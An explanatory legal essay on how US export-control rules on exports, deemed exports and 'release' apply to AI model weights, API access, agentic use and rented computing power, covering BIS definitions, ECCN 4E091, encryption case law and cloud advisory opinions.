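# The limits of US deemed-export and "release" rules for AI used through APIs and rented computing power

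## What US law counts as an export, and the ways AI capability is delivered

United States export controls let the federal government require a company or person to get a license before sending certain goods, software or information abroad. The most important of these controls for artificial intelligence are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Most exports covered by the EAR cross a border, physically or electronically, but showing a design to a foreign engineer in a California firm's own office can also count as an export.

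Rules of this kind are hard to apply to AI services. Suppose a person in Jakarta types a question to a model running on a server in Virginia and reads the answer. The model's weights (the learned numbers that, together with its architecture, make up the working model) never left Virginia, and the user saw neither the weights nor any source code. But the user did get to use the model, including any ability it has to find security holes in software. Whether the provider has exported anything was unsettled in 2026, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which followed a Commerce Department order that the AI company Anthropic block foreign persons' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

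Part of the difficulty is that "controlling a model" can mean several things. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes control of the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any access to the running model. In the Jakarta case, the weights did not move, but the answer went abroad, and its legal status depends on its content. Access is harder to classify because it doesn't clearly fit any of the items or events that the EAR define.

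### Congress, BIS and the regulations

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act directs the agency to use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as national security and foreign policy make necessary. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, an export "includes" sending an item out of the country in any manner, as well as the "release or transfer" of source code or technology relating to the item to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export. The Harvard Law Review essay attributes BIS's power over deemed exports to Congress's acquiescence in the agency's existing practice. That seems to understate Congress's role, since Congress wrote the idea into the definition.

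Congress wrote that export "includes" those two things, which leaves room for others, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that export "means" the things on its own list, which does not. The bureau's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, also includes a caution that it shows only how far the agency has exercised its legal authority and does not define that authority. Whether the current regulations cover remote use of a model is therefore a separate question from whether BIS could rewrite them to do so without new legislation. Someone defending a broad power would rely on the word "includes". An opponent could reply that both of the statute's examples involve an item going somewhere or information reaching someone, and that anything BIS adds should resemble them. A broad reading of the statute would not change what the current regulations mean.

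Most of the operative wording dates from June 2016, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2016) revised its definitions of export, release, technology and foreign person. That wording was still in force in April 2026. BIS amended Part 734 again in November 2026, in a rule mostly about chips, but the rule's summary in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) mentions no change to what counts as an export or a release.

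### What can be an item

The EAR control items, which include commodities, software and technology but not services. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Industry has relied widely on these opinions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

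"Technology" has a narrower meaning in the EAR than in ordinary English, where an advanced AI model would clearly qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines it as information "necessary" for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The drawings a factory uses to build a jet engine are therefore technology, but the engine itself is not. The information can take almost any form, including blueprints, formulae, manuals, a conversation, or something a visitor sees on a factory floor. BIS's list of forms includes "models", but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, so it was not written with systems like Claude in mind. To treat an AI model as technology, someone has to identify the item that the model is information about.

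Information can be technology and still fall outside the entries on the control list, which often cover only "required" technology. BIS confines that term to the portion of technology "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. In the agency's example, a product is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C get a manufacturer only to 399 MHz, and adding methods D and E gets it to 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are "required" technology, even though the manufacturer uses all five methods. (The current EAR text uses "necessary" to define technology and "required" to limit how much of it an entry covers, although Mayer Brown describes the EAR as putting "required" where the statute has "necessary".) The distinction could matter for AI, since a model's answer might substantially help someone build a controlled device and still, like method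 A, not be "required" technology.

Every item in the United States is subject to the EAR, and so is every item of US origin, wherever it is. Some foreign-made items are also covered, if they contain enough controlled US content or are the direct product of certain US technology or software. A model on a server in Virginia is in the United States, so BIS has jurisdiction over it if it counts as an item and no exclusion applies.

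The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cautions that an item can be subject to the EAR without requiring a license. The Commerce Control List covers the items BIS has singled out, each under an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and all other items subject to the regulations are labeled EAR99. Some material is outside the regulations, such as published information and software, the results of fundamental research, what a university teaches in a catalog course, and the contents of open patent applications. Information that does not meet the definition of technology is also outside them, apart from some rules on foreign boycotts, which is why a model in Virginia can send a sonnet to Jakarta without a license.

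### Export, reexport, in-country transfer and deemed export

An engineer in Ohio who emails a controlled design file to a laboratory in Germany has exported it. BIS defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. If the laboratory forwards the file to a partner in Brazil, that is a reexport, because the file goes from one foreign country to another. If the Brazilian partner then passes the file to another Brazilian company, or keeps it but switches its use from civilian to missile work, that is an in-country transfer, meaning a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country.

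Back in Ohio, meanwhile, a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa reads the file at the next desk. Nothing has left the building, but the firm has made a deemed export to India. Had the same colleague read it at the German laboratory, that would have been a deemed reexport, although BIS exempts many such cases where the foreign employer is itself allowed to have the technology and meets certain conditions. (The definitions of export and reexport have a further limb, on handing over control of spacecraft.)

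An individual is a "foreign person" unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a protected person such as a refugee or asylee. The term also covers foreign governments, international organizations, and companies that are not incorporated or organized to do business in the United States. With a green card, the Indian engineer would fall outside the rule. The rule uses a person's most recently acquired citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a French citizen counts as French. Unlike an employer, the provider of an online service usually does not have these facts on file.

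### Release, and the verb "reveals"

Deemed exports depend on release, and the Bureau of Industry and Security recognizes two ways to release technology or source code covered by the EAR. One is "visual or other inspection" of an item, when the inspection "reveals" the technology or source code to a foreign person. The other is "oral or written exchanges with a foreign person" of the technology or source code, in the United States or abroad.

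A foreign visitor's walk through a chip plant is a release only if it "reveals" information about how to make or run the machines. Before 2016, the rule covered foreign nationals' visual inspection of US-origin equipment and facilities and did not mention what they learned from it. When BIS changed the wording, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either.

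So the test depends on what a person has learned, and people can make extensive use of a technology without learning how it works, as airline passengers do with jet engines. For most of the history of export controls, this distinction mattered little because a foreign customer who wanted to use a machine generally had to take delivery of it, and delivery is an export whatever the customer learns. With remote computing, the customer can use the machine without taking delivery.

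The definition of a deemed export covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code. The government seems to have only a weak argument that "otherwise transferring" includes remote access, because BIS defines a transfer as a shipment, transmission or release of items. Either an item has to move or some information has to be revealed.

BIS also excludes object code from deemed exports. The University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* defines source code as the statements a programmer writes, and object code as the compiled, machine-readable instructions that the processor carries out. A firm can give a foreign employee in Ohio the compiled copy of a controlled program without making a deemed export. Emailing the same file to Germany is an ordinary export of software, because the exclusion covers only deemed exports. (Encryption software has its own definition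 of export.) The exclusion is consistent with the word "reveals", because someone who runs a compiled program sees what it does but would have to work hard to recover how its authors wrote it.

Some related rules follow the same reasoning. A company may send unclassified technology abroad without exporting it if the file has end-to-end encryption of a specified strength and the company does not intentionally store it in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Someone without the key cannot read the file. A person who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that an unauthorized release will follow, needs the same kind of authorization as for the technology itself. BIS comes closer to controlling use with software license keys, which it classifies under the same ECCN as the software or hardware they let a customer use, although the license requirement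 for the key still follows from the one for the product.

### The order of the license questions

An exporter can work through four questions to find out whether a transaction needs a license. If the answer to any of the first three is "no", the transaction doesn't need one.

1. Is there an item subject to the EAR?
2. Is there a controlled event, meaning an export, a reexport, an in-country transfer, or a release that counts as one of the first two?
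3. Does a control apply to that event, because of what the item is and where it is going, or because of who will use it and for what?
4. Does an exclusion or a License Exception (a standing authorization with conditions attached) remove the need for a license?

List-based controls depend on an item's ECCN. Each entry on the list gives the reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and the Country Chart shows which destinations require a license for each reason. The list no longer has an entry for model weights. A January 2025 rule added one, ECCN 4E091, but BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

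End-use controls apply because of how an item will be used or who will use it, and many of them depend on what the exporter knows. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge from a person's willful avoidance of the facts, so a company gains little by not asking about the use or the user.

A shipment of advanced AI chips to a data center in Malaysia shows how the steps fit together. The chips are commodities with their own ECCN, and shipping them from the United States is an export. Since November 19, 2026, advanced chips have needed a license for Malaysia because of the destination, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For a data center anywhere in the world, the exporter also needs a license if it knows that the center will use the chips to supply "significant"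 computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS excludes buyers with US headquarters from the Malaysia requirement, subject to reporting, and commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, from the end-use requirement. BIS wrote the end-use rule out of concern about customers who use the chips remotely, but it attached the license requirement to moving the chips or changing their use, where there is plainly an item and a controlled event.

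Exclusions can take effect earlier than their place in the list suggests. Software that a company has published is not subject to the EAR at all. A file sent under qualifying encryption is still subject to the EAR, but sending it is not an export. A License Exception, by contrast, authorizes an export that would otherwise need a license.

BIS can also skip public rulemaking and notify a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that specified transactions now need a license. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took this form. Such a letter can impose a control where none existed. But as Mayer Brown describes it, the provision the Commerce Department cited in the order allows license requirements on exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to the EAR. The letter therefore has no effect unless the company is exporting, reexporting or transferring something, so the question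 about the person in Jakarta remains.

### Five ways to deliver AI capability

A foreign person can gain an AI capability from an American company in at least five ways. They overlap in practice (someone who rents chips may use them to run weights from another source), but the license questions have different answers for each.

1. Showing code or designs. A developer lets a foreign person read a model's source code, or explains in conversation or in writing how the company built and trained it.  What passes between them is information, which is the situation that the definition of release describes most directly.

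2. Handing over weights. The company sends the file of weights or lets someone download it, and the recipient can then run the model on any sufficiently powerful computers, with no further help. Rozenshtein considers the weights the cleanest fit for export control.

3. Answering API requests. Through an application programming interface (API), the user sends requests to the provider's servers and gets results back, as in the Jakarta case. The weights stay on the server, and the user has the model's abilities only for as long as the provider keeps answering.

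4. Letting a model act on a user's behalf. The user sets a goal, and the model, still on the provider's servers, pursues it by writing and running programs or operating other computer systems. The user may end up with the result, say a working program or a way into someone's network, without reading or understanding any of the steps that led to it.

5. Renting chips. The customer pays for time on advanced chips in someone else's data center, an arrangement known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and trains or runs its own model there. The chips never reach the customer, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the closing of that route around the chip controls, through data centers in third countries, as the purpose of the November rule.

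## Source code, know-how and model weights: where the release test works

The release test suits information that a person can carry away and use to rebuild an item. Someone with a chip's design files can give them to a factory, and someone with a program's source code can compile it, alter it or write a competing version. The disclosure also happens on a particular day and to a particular person, so a company can apply for a license beforehand and an investigator can later work out who showed what to whom. A company can close an account or ask for a leased machine back, but it can't make an engineer forget a circuit layout, which is a good reason to require permission in advance.

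### A foreign engineer at an American laboratory

Suppose an AI laboratory in San Francisco hires an engineer who is in the country on a work visa and whose only citizenship is Chinese. She studies the detailed design of a chip the laboratory is developing and the source code it will use to train its next model.

Both files are in the United States, so both are subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. The chip design is technology because the laboratory needs it to develop and produce the chip. Its place on the control list depends on how powerful the chip is. One entry, ECCN 3A090.a, covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more and some less powerful chips with a high performance density, according to *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary of the January 2025 AI rules. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length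 of the operation, so a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of exactly 4,800. The "required" technology for developing or producing such a chip comes under a companion entry, 3E001.

The training code is source code, and therefore software. The list has no entry specifically for AI training code, so the code is EAR99 unless a broader entry describes what it does.

The engineer's reading is a release of both files because her inspection revealed technology in one and source code in the other. If she had only walked past a colleague's screen, there would probably have been no release. The release occurred on the day she read the files, even if the laboratory gave her an account weeks earlier, because the account alone revealed nothing.

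Because she is a Chinese citizen, the laboratory has made a deemed export to China. If she had become a permanent resident of Canada before moving to California, it would have been a deemed export to Canada. Foreign permanent residency can be hard to establish, though an employer can at least ask for documents. Four commenters raised deemed-export problems, mainly this one, when BIS was revising its definitions. BIS found merit in the comments but considered the issues too complex to resolve in that rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, 2016).

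For the chip design, the laboratory has to check whether the controls on that technology require a license for China and whether they apply to deemed exports, because BIS sometimes exempts deemed exports from a particular control. If a license is necessary, the laboratory must get one before she opens the file or keep her out of it. The EAR99 training code will ordinarily need no license, even though it might be more valuable to a competitor than the chip design. The release test gives a clear answer for both files, but it doesn't settle whether the government has restricted the information in them.

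### Encryption code and the First Amendment

The government had a long fight in the 1990s over whether it could require a license to publish encryption code. The State Department controlled encryption as a munition until the end of 1996, when the Commerce Department took over most of it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the source code and discuss it with other researchers. The State Department told him he needed a license, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him 2–1 in May 1999. The majority said cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it takes place, because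 it gave officials broad discretion and did not provide for prompt court review. The judges expressed no view on object code. A few months later the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion for rehearing by a larger panel, but the government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never happened. The opinion is not binding precedent, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

*Junger v. Daley* left a more durable ruling. Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the printed book chapter containing the code but would need a license to export the same programs in electronic form. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It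 added that source code also makes computers do things, and that judges should consider this when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. The court sent the case back to the lower court in light of the new rules.

The regulations still treat printed and electronic code differently. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk is, unless it is publicly available and meets further conditions. This distinction is hard to defend if the concern is what a reader learns, since anyone can type in or scan the printed code. It makes more sense as a control on files that a machine can use immediately.

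Model weights are even further from ordinary speech than electronic source code. Both courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to communicate. Nobody writes weights by hand, and researchers study them by running experiments. A company seeking constitutional protection for a weights file would probably need an argument that isn't in either case.

### The 2016 definitions

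Before 2016, the definition of "release" covered visual inspection, "oral exchanges of information", and the use abroad of personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

The new wording covers inspection by touch or hearing as well as by sight. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that a brief look is not necessarily a release and that potential access never is, because by definition it reveals nothing. Three commenters worried that the new text didn't make this explicit and asked BIS to add a word such as "actually" before "reveals". BIS replied that the intent was clear and that more modifiers would only complicate the text.

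BIS made a related change to its draft definition of technology, which had referred to information "gleaned" through visual inspection. One commenter objected that what a person can glean depends on their ability, which an exporter can't know, and suggested "revealed" as more objective. BIS agreed. The change shifted attention to what the exporter disclosed, though the viewer's ability must still matter in practice, since a chip designer will learn more from a minute with a circuit diagram than a lawyer will.

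BIS removed the branch on personal knowledge. It had first proposed to keep a version for Americans abroad who use their expertise in a way that reveals technology to foreigners, but then decided that inspection and oral or written exchanges already covered those cases. An engineer who flies to Seoul and teaches a Korean team a controlled production method still releases technology, because the teaching is an oral or written exchange.

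BIS's remarks about brief looks and potential access appear in its explanation of the 2016 rule and its published guidance, not in the regulation itself. They are good evidence of what BIS meant by "reveals", and companies have had ten years to rely on them. But BIS could try to abandon them more easily than it could change the regulation.

Under the potential-access statement, an AI laboratory that gives 500 foreign employees permission to open a code repository makes a deemed export only to those who open it and read controlled material. A cautious laboratory will probably restrict the permissions anyway, because deciding in advance who gets an account is much easier than showing, two years later, who read what.

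### Published material and fundamental research

The exclusion for published material is broad. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts unclassified material as published once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The Bureau's examples include an open library, an open conference and a public website. Submitting a manuscript or algorithm to a journal also counts if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. Copyright does not count as a restriction.

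A company can remove its own unclassified material from the EAR by publishing it. During the 2016 revision, one commenter pointed out that releasing controlled technology would seem to end the control, and another called internet posting a "loophole". The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. It also agreed with a commenter that the definition of "published" doesn't seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner, and noted that other laws cover those cases. That leaves some doubt about whether the EAR still applies to stolen model weights posted on a public website.

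The same exclusion covers open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Some developers' licenses limit who may redistribute a model or what it may be used for. A ban on redistribution looks like a restriction on "further dissemination", so the exclusion may not apply to a model released under one.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the exclusion gives Anthropic a "plausible out" for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it covers widely disseminated software. That argument seems weak for the weights. BIS treats a subscription open to anyone as a way of publishing information, but Claude subscribers get answers, not the weights, which Anthropic has kept private.

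The exclusion has exceptions. Published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless it meets the extra conditions. Certain files for making guns also remain subject to the EAR when someone has posted them online in a form "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool or a 3D printer. In both cases BIS has kept control of public files because of what a machine can do with them, regardless of what a reader might learn from them. BIS could write a similar exception for published weights, but it has not done so.

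Fundamental research has a separate exclusion, which goes back to a 1985 presidential directive. It covers technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics if researchers ordinarily publish and share the results of such research, intend to publish these results, and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The research can take place at a company or a university. In the 2016 revision, BIS first proposed to exclude only "technology". Thirty-two commenters objected that this was too narrow, some arguing that researchers may write their findings in a computer language as easily as in English, and BIS added software.

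The exclusion covers what the research produces but does not automatically cover its inputs. If a chip company lends controlled design files to a university team, the files are still subject to the EAR, even if none of the team's discoveries are. An AI company's paper on a new training method can qualify for the exclusion, even while patent lawyers briefly hold it back to protect the company's rights. But if the company decides to keep the method secret, the method becomes subject to the EAR. Leading laboratories have chosen to keep secret most of what they would least like to lose, such as their training code and the weights of their best models.

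### Encrypted files, passwords and keys

The 2016 rule also has an encryption exclusion that covers files in the cloud. The sender must encrypt the file before it crosses any national border, and it must stay encrypted until it reaches the recipient or the recipient's own "security boundary" within one country. Companies had told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that their systems often decrypt and re-encrypt data internally, for example to scan for viruses. BIS allows this as long as no third party gets the means of decryption.

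A laboratory can therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights on a rented server in Germany without exporting them, but it loses the exclusion if it gives the German operator the key. The exclusion is less useful to AI companies that want to run models abroad, because a computer ordinarily has to decrypt weights to use them, and the company must then make sure that nobody else at the data center has the means to decrypt them.

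The encryption exclusion would be a loophole if people could freely send the keys. BIS first proposed to define sending a key as an export. Commenters objected that this might turn every password into a separate controlled item, so BIS adopted the present rule, which applies only if the sender knows that an unauthorized release will result.

Someone who uses the password to obtain the information is also responsible, and BIS does not require knowledge on that person's part. Its example is a hacker who breaks into a company's database and copies controlled technology. The hacker has caused the release, but the company has not unless it conspired with the hacker or put the file there knowing what would happen. At the San Francisco laboratory, an administrator violates the rule by sending the Chinese engineer a password to the chip designs, knowing that she will read them without a license.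 The engineer also violates it if she opens them, even if she had no idea that they were controlled.

Under the password rule, "release" of software includes object code as well as source code, but the definition of a deemed export excludes object code. A person who sends a controlled program's download password to someone in another country therefore can't avoid the password rule by pointing out that the program is unreadable.

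The separate provision on software license keys can affect a customer that already has the product. If BIS puts a customer on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a license to receive specified items, then a later renewal key can need a license even though the original sale did not. (The provision does not apply to keys that unlock dormant features.)

### What kind of item are weights?

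Weights can be copied, stolen and emailed like source code, but reading them reveals almost nothing. An engineer who scrolls through the first thousand numbers of a trillion-parameter model has seen one billionth of it and learned nothing, yet she can run the model if she has the whole file, the accompanying code and enough chips. There are at least three ways to classify weights under the EAR. Under all of them, sending the file abroad is an export of an item, but they differ on whether a laboratory makes a deemed export when it gives a copy to a foreign employee in the United States.

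The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to weights is "probably a technology release", citing Rozenshtein's description of them as "the actual technology item itself". On this reading, a foreign employee who receives the weights has received a deemed export. But technology in the EAR is information about how to develop, produce or use an item, so calling the weights the item itself doesn't explain why they count as technology. The best explanation is probably that the weights are information necessary to operate the model, and the whole model is the item. That is a little circular, since the weights are most of the model. It also fits poorly with the word "reveals" in the release test, because the employee can have every number and still not know how to build anything.

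*Weights as software.* The EAR define software in terms of programs, which are sequences of instructions. Weights are numbers that a program uses in its calculations, so they look more like data. But the program that runs a large model is fairly short and generic, and nearly everything distinctive about the model's behavior comes from the weights. If weights are software, giving them to a foreign employee would be a deemed export only if they were source code. They almost certainly are not, because no programmer wrote them.

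The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its deemed-export rule as treating source code "as technology", and it left object code out. Model weights resemble object code in that a computer produces them automatically from code and data that people chose, and they work without being intelligible. If BIS or a court accepted the comparison, a foreign employee in San Francisco could have the whole weights file on a laptop without any deemed export, though taking the laptop home to Shanghai would still be an export.

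The comparison is imperfect because weights are much easier to adapt than object code. A skilled recipient can train the model further, remove its refusals or compress it to run on cheaper machines. But the weights do not contain the training recipe, so they are a poor guide to building the next model.

The object-code reading seems closest to the logic of the release test, because the test depends on what the recipient learns, and someone can use weights without learning much from them. The technology reading has more official support, because BIS used it when it put weights on the control list. It also better fits the government's concern about what a foreign recipient could do with the file.

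### ECCN 4E091

BIS dealt with the uncertainty in January 2025 by giving weights their own entry, ECCN 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The "E" classifies weights as technology rather than software, which has a "D". The rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, also set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. BIS wanted the weights of the most advanced American models to be stored abroad only under strict security conditions, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025).

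The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, counting both initial and later training. BIS used the amount of computation as a proxy for a model's capability. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 58 days to reach the threshold. The threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), so no existing model was affected.

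BIS did not control open-weight models, since published technology is not subject to the EAR. It also excluded any closed model that had taken less training than someone would need to match the best open-weight model, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved. The exclusion was sensible, because there is little point in restricting a closed model when a foreign company can download one as good. It also meant that a company could free its competitors from the control by publishing a powerful model.

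Companies often start from an open model and train it further in private. Under a separate test for these cases, the new model was controlled only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a 25 percent share, whichever was higher. Perkins Coie describes the share as 25 percent of the new model's total training, whereas ArentFox Schiff describes it as 25 percent of the training of the most advanced open-weight model. If a company started from the most advanced open model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and added 4 × 10^25, the limit would be 6 × 10^25 on Perkins Coie's reading and 5 × 10^25 on ArentFox Schiff's, so the new model would not be controlled on either. If the company added 8 × 10^25, the limits would be 7 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, and BIS would control the new model on both readings.

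A company needed a license to send covered weights anywhere in the world. A License Exception applied to companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, if they kept the weights in a secure facility outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications for recipients headquartered elsewhere. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign companies had trained abroad on chips covered by the EAR, in effect treating the weights as a product of the data center.

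Most foreign staff were exempt, because no license was needed for deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. The Chinese engineer in San Francisco could have worked directly on the weights if she was a permanent regular employee, while a Chinese visiting researcher or short-term contractor might have needed a license. BIS would not have needed this exemption if it had thought of weights as object code. It evidently believed that giving an employee the weights could be a deemed export, but that requiring licenses for so many of the laboratories' own researchers would do more harm than good.

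BIS removed the entry on November 19, 2026, but accounts of when it ended are often muddled. BIS released the original rule on January 13, 2025, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, under the Trump administration, it announced the rule's "rescission" in a press release, and the Harvard Law Review essay accordingly describes the rule as rescinded in May 2025. But a press release does not remove text from the Code of Federal Regulations. Morrison Foerster says more carefully that BIS announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The official text of August 17, 2026 still contained the provision on foreign-made weights, with its references to 4E091. The November 2026 rule that removed the entry is otherwise mostly about chips and took effect the day it was published. In it, BIS describes the change as formalizing the rescission announced in 2025.

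For about 18 months, the entry remained in the regulations but BIS did not enforce it. A company that sent covered weights to a non-partner country in March 2026, for example, was relying on the agency's announcement, because the regulation still required a license. The entry was still in place in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to its two models, but the department based that order on other provisions.

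### What controls weights now

Unpublished weights in the United States count as an item on any of the three readings, so they are subject to the EAR even without 4E091. Unless another entry describes them, they are EAR99. A company can send EAR99 items to most of the world without a license, but it needs one to send them to embargoed destinations such as Cuba and North Korea, to many parties on the Entity List, or to a recipient it knows is, for example, a Chinese military-intelligence body. BIS can also send an individual company an is-informed letter about a particular model.

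Somewhat oddly, an American laboratory can generally send the weights of its best model to an Indonesian-owned company in Jakarta without a license, but since November 19, 2026 it has needed a license to send that company the advanced chips to run them on. There are practical arguments for controlling the chips, which are easier to count and harder to copy than weights. But once weights have left the country, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back, and the recipient can run them on any adequate chips it already has.

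The rules on foreign staff are looser still. Companies rarely need a license for a deemed export of EAR99 technology, so it makes little difference now whether weights count as technology or as something like object code. The distinction would matter again if BIS put weights back on the control list without an exemption for employees, or if it sent a letter forbidding the release of a particular model to foreign persons.

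## Using a model over an API

Most people who use a commercial AI model want answers and have no interest in its weights. The provider can supply those answers from its own computers without sharing the weights.

To use a model over an API, the user's program typically sends the provider a prompt and an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. A server splits the prompt into short pieces of text called tokens and converts them to numbers. It runs these numbers through the model's weights to estimate which token should come next, adds one token to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The user receives the answer as text.

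As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The answer the user receives is not an excerpt from the weights, and it is far smaller. A 500-word answer takes up about three kilobytes, while a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, more than 300 million times as much. Some users also download a small program for sending requests, or read the provider's manuals, but these are outside the EAR if the provider has published them.

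### One user in Toronto and one in Ohio

Two Canadian citizens, one living in Toronto and the other working in Ohio on a visa, might each ask the same model to look for security holes in a program. The model runs on a server in Virginia and gives them both the same answer.

For the woman in Toronto, the first license question is whether the model is subject to the EAR. It is, if it counts as an item at all, because it is in the United States. The second question is whether there has been an export, which for someone abroad means an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. Her prompt enters the country, and the EAR do not control imports, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in 2016. The model stays in the United States and only the answer leaves, so the provider has exported nothing that needs a license unless the answer itself contains controlled information.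 The deemed-export rule does not apply because she is not in the United States.

The man in Ohio is a foreign person unless he has a green card or protected status. His job makes no difference, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* include tourists, students and airline crews in the rule. Sending his answer from Virginia to Ohio is not an export, so the remaining question is whether technology or source code was released to him. He can't inspect the model, only its answer. He has certainly had a written exchange, and even emails and shared-screen video calls can count, according to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*. But the exchange must be of technology or source code, and he has only exchanged messages with software that nobody has given him or explained to him.

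A provider that offers a model over an API does not export it to a user in Toronto, because the model hasn't moved, or make a deemed export to a foreign national in Ohio, because nobody has revealed anything about the model to him. If the man in Ohio travels to Toronto and sends the same prompt from there, the first reason applies instead of the second, although he sees the same thing on his screen.

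Even if one of these transactions were an export, it would ordinarily need no license, because models that are not on the control list can usually go to Canada without one. Whether API access counted as an export therefore made little practical difference to users like these until the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

### The three opinions on cloud computing

BIS had faced much the same problem with ordinary software. Companies can ask the agency how the EAR apply to their plans, and it answers in letters called advisory opinions. Three of these, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, deal with cloud computing.

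The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) wrote the first in reply to an inquiry about companies that let customers store data or run programs on the companies' machines. The inquirer told BIS that the provider could not see what program a customer was running, and that any software customers had to download was generally open source. The inquirer mainly asked whether such a service is subject to the EAR if the provider transfers no controlled software or technology. BIS answered that it is not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

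That reasoning protects the service but not everything a provider might send along with it. BIS added that sending software subject to the EAR would be an export, and that unpublished manuals or consulting on how to use the service would be technology subject to the EAR. An AI company whose engineers privately coach a foreign customer could therefore be exporting technology even though the API service is not an export. (The technology would usually be EAR99.)

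BIS also identified a rule that does cover services. An American needs a license to perform any service that they know will directly assist work on missiles in certain countries, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. The rule applies even if nothing crosses a border, so it can cover an answer from an AI model. But a provider that can't see its customers' programs will rarely know that it is assisting such work. A provider that scans prompts for signs of misuse is more likely to know.

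BIS also considered who exports the results when a customer downloads them. It reasoned that the customer gets the main benefit and so is the principal party. But the EAR define an exporter as someone in the United States, so a foreign customer can't be one. BIS concluded that the provider isn't the exporter either, unless it is acting as the customer's agent. So when a foreign customer downloads results, there seems to be no exporter unless the provider is its agent. This gap may have been tolerable when customers ran their own programs on their own data, but it is harder to accept when an AI company's model writes the answer.

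The inquirer also asked about License Exception APP, which let companies export some computers on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not access them, "physically or computationally". BIS said the condition still applied to a provider that used such a computer in a cloud, except where nobody could tell which machine a user was reaching. So BIS had already restricted remote use by 2009, but as a condition on exported computers.

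BIS also told the inquirer that providers need not ask customers their nationality, but it warned that Treasury Department sanctions might still apply and that different facts might create different obligations. For AI, the most important difference is that the customer in the 2009 letter supplied the program and rented the computing power, while an API customer supplies only the prompt. The letter's facts therefore make it a better guide to renting chips than to using someone else's model.

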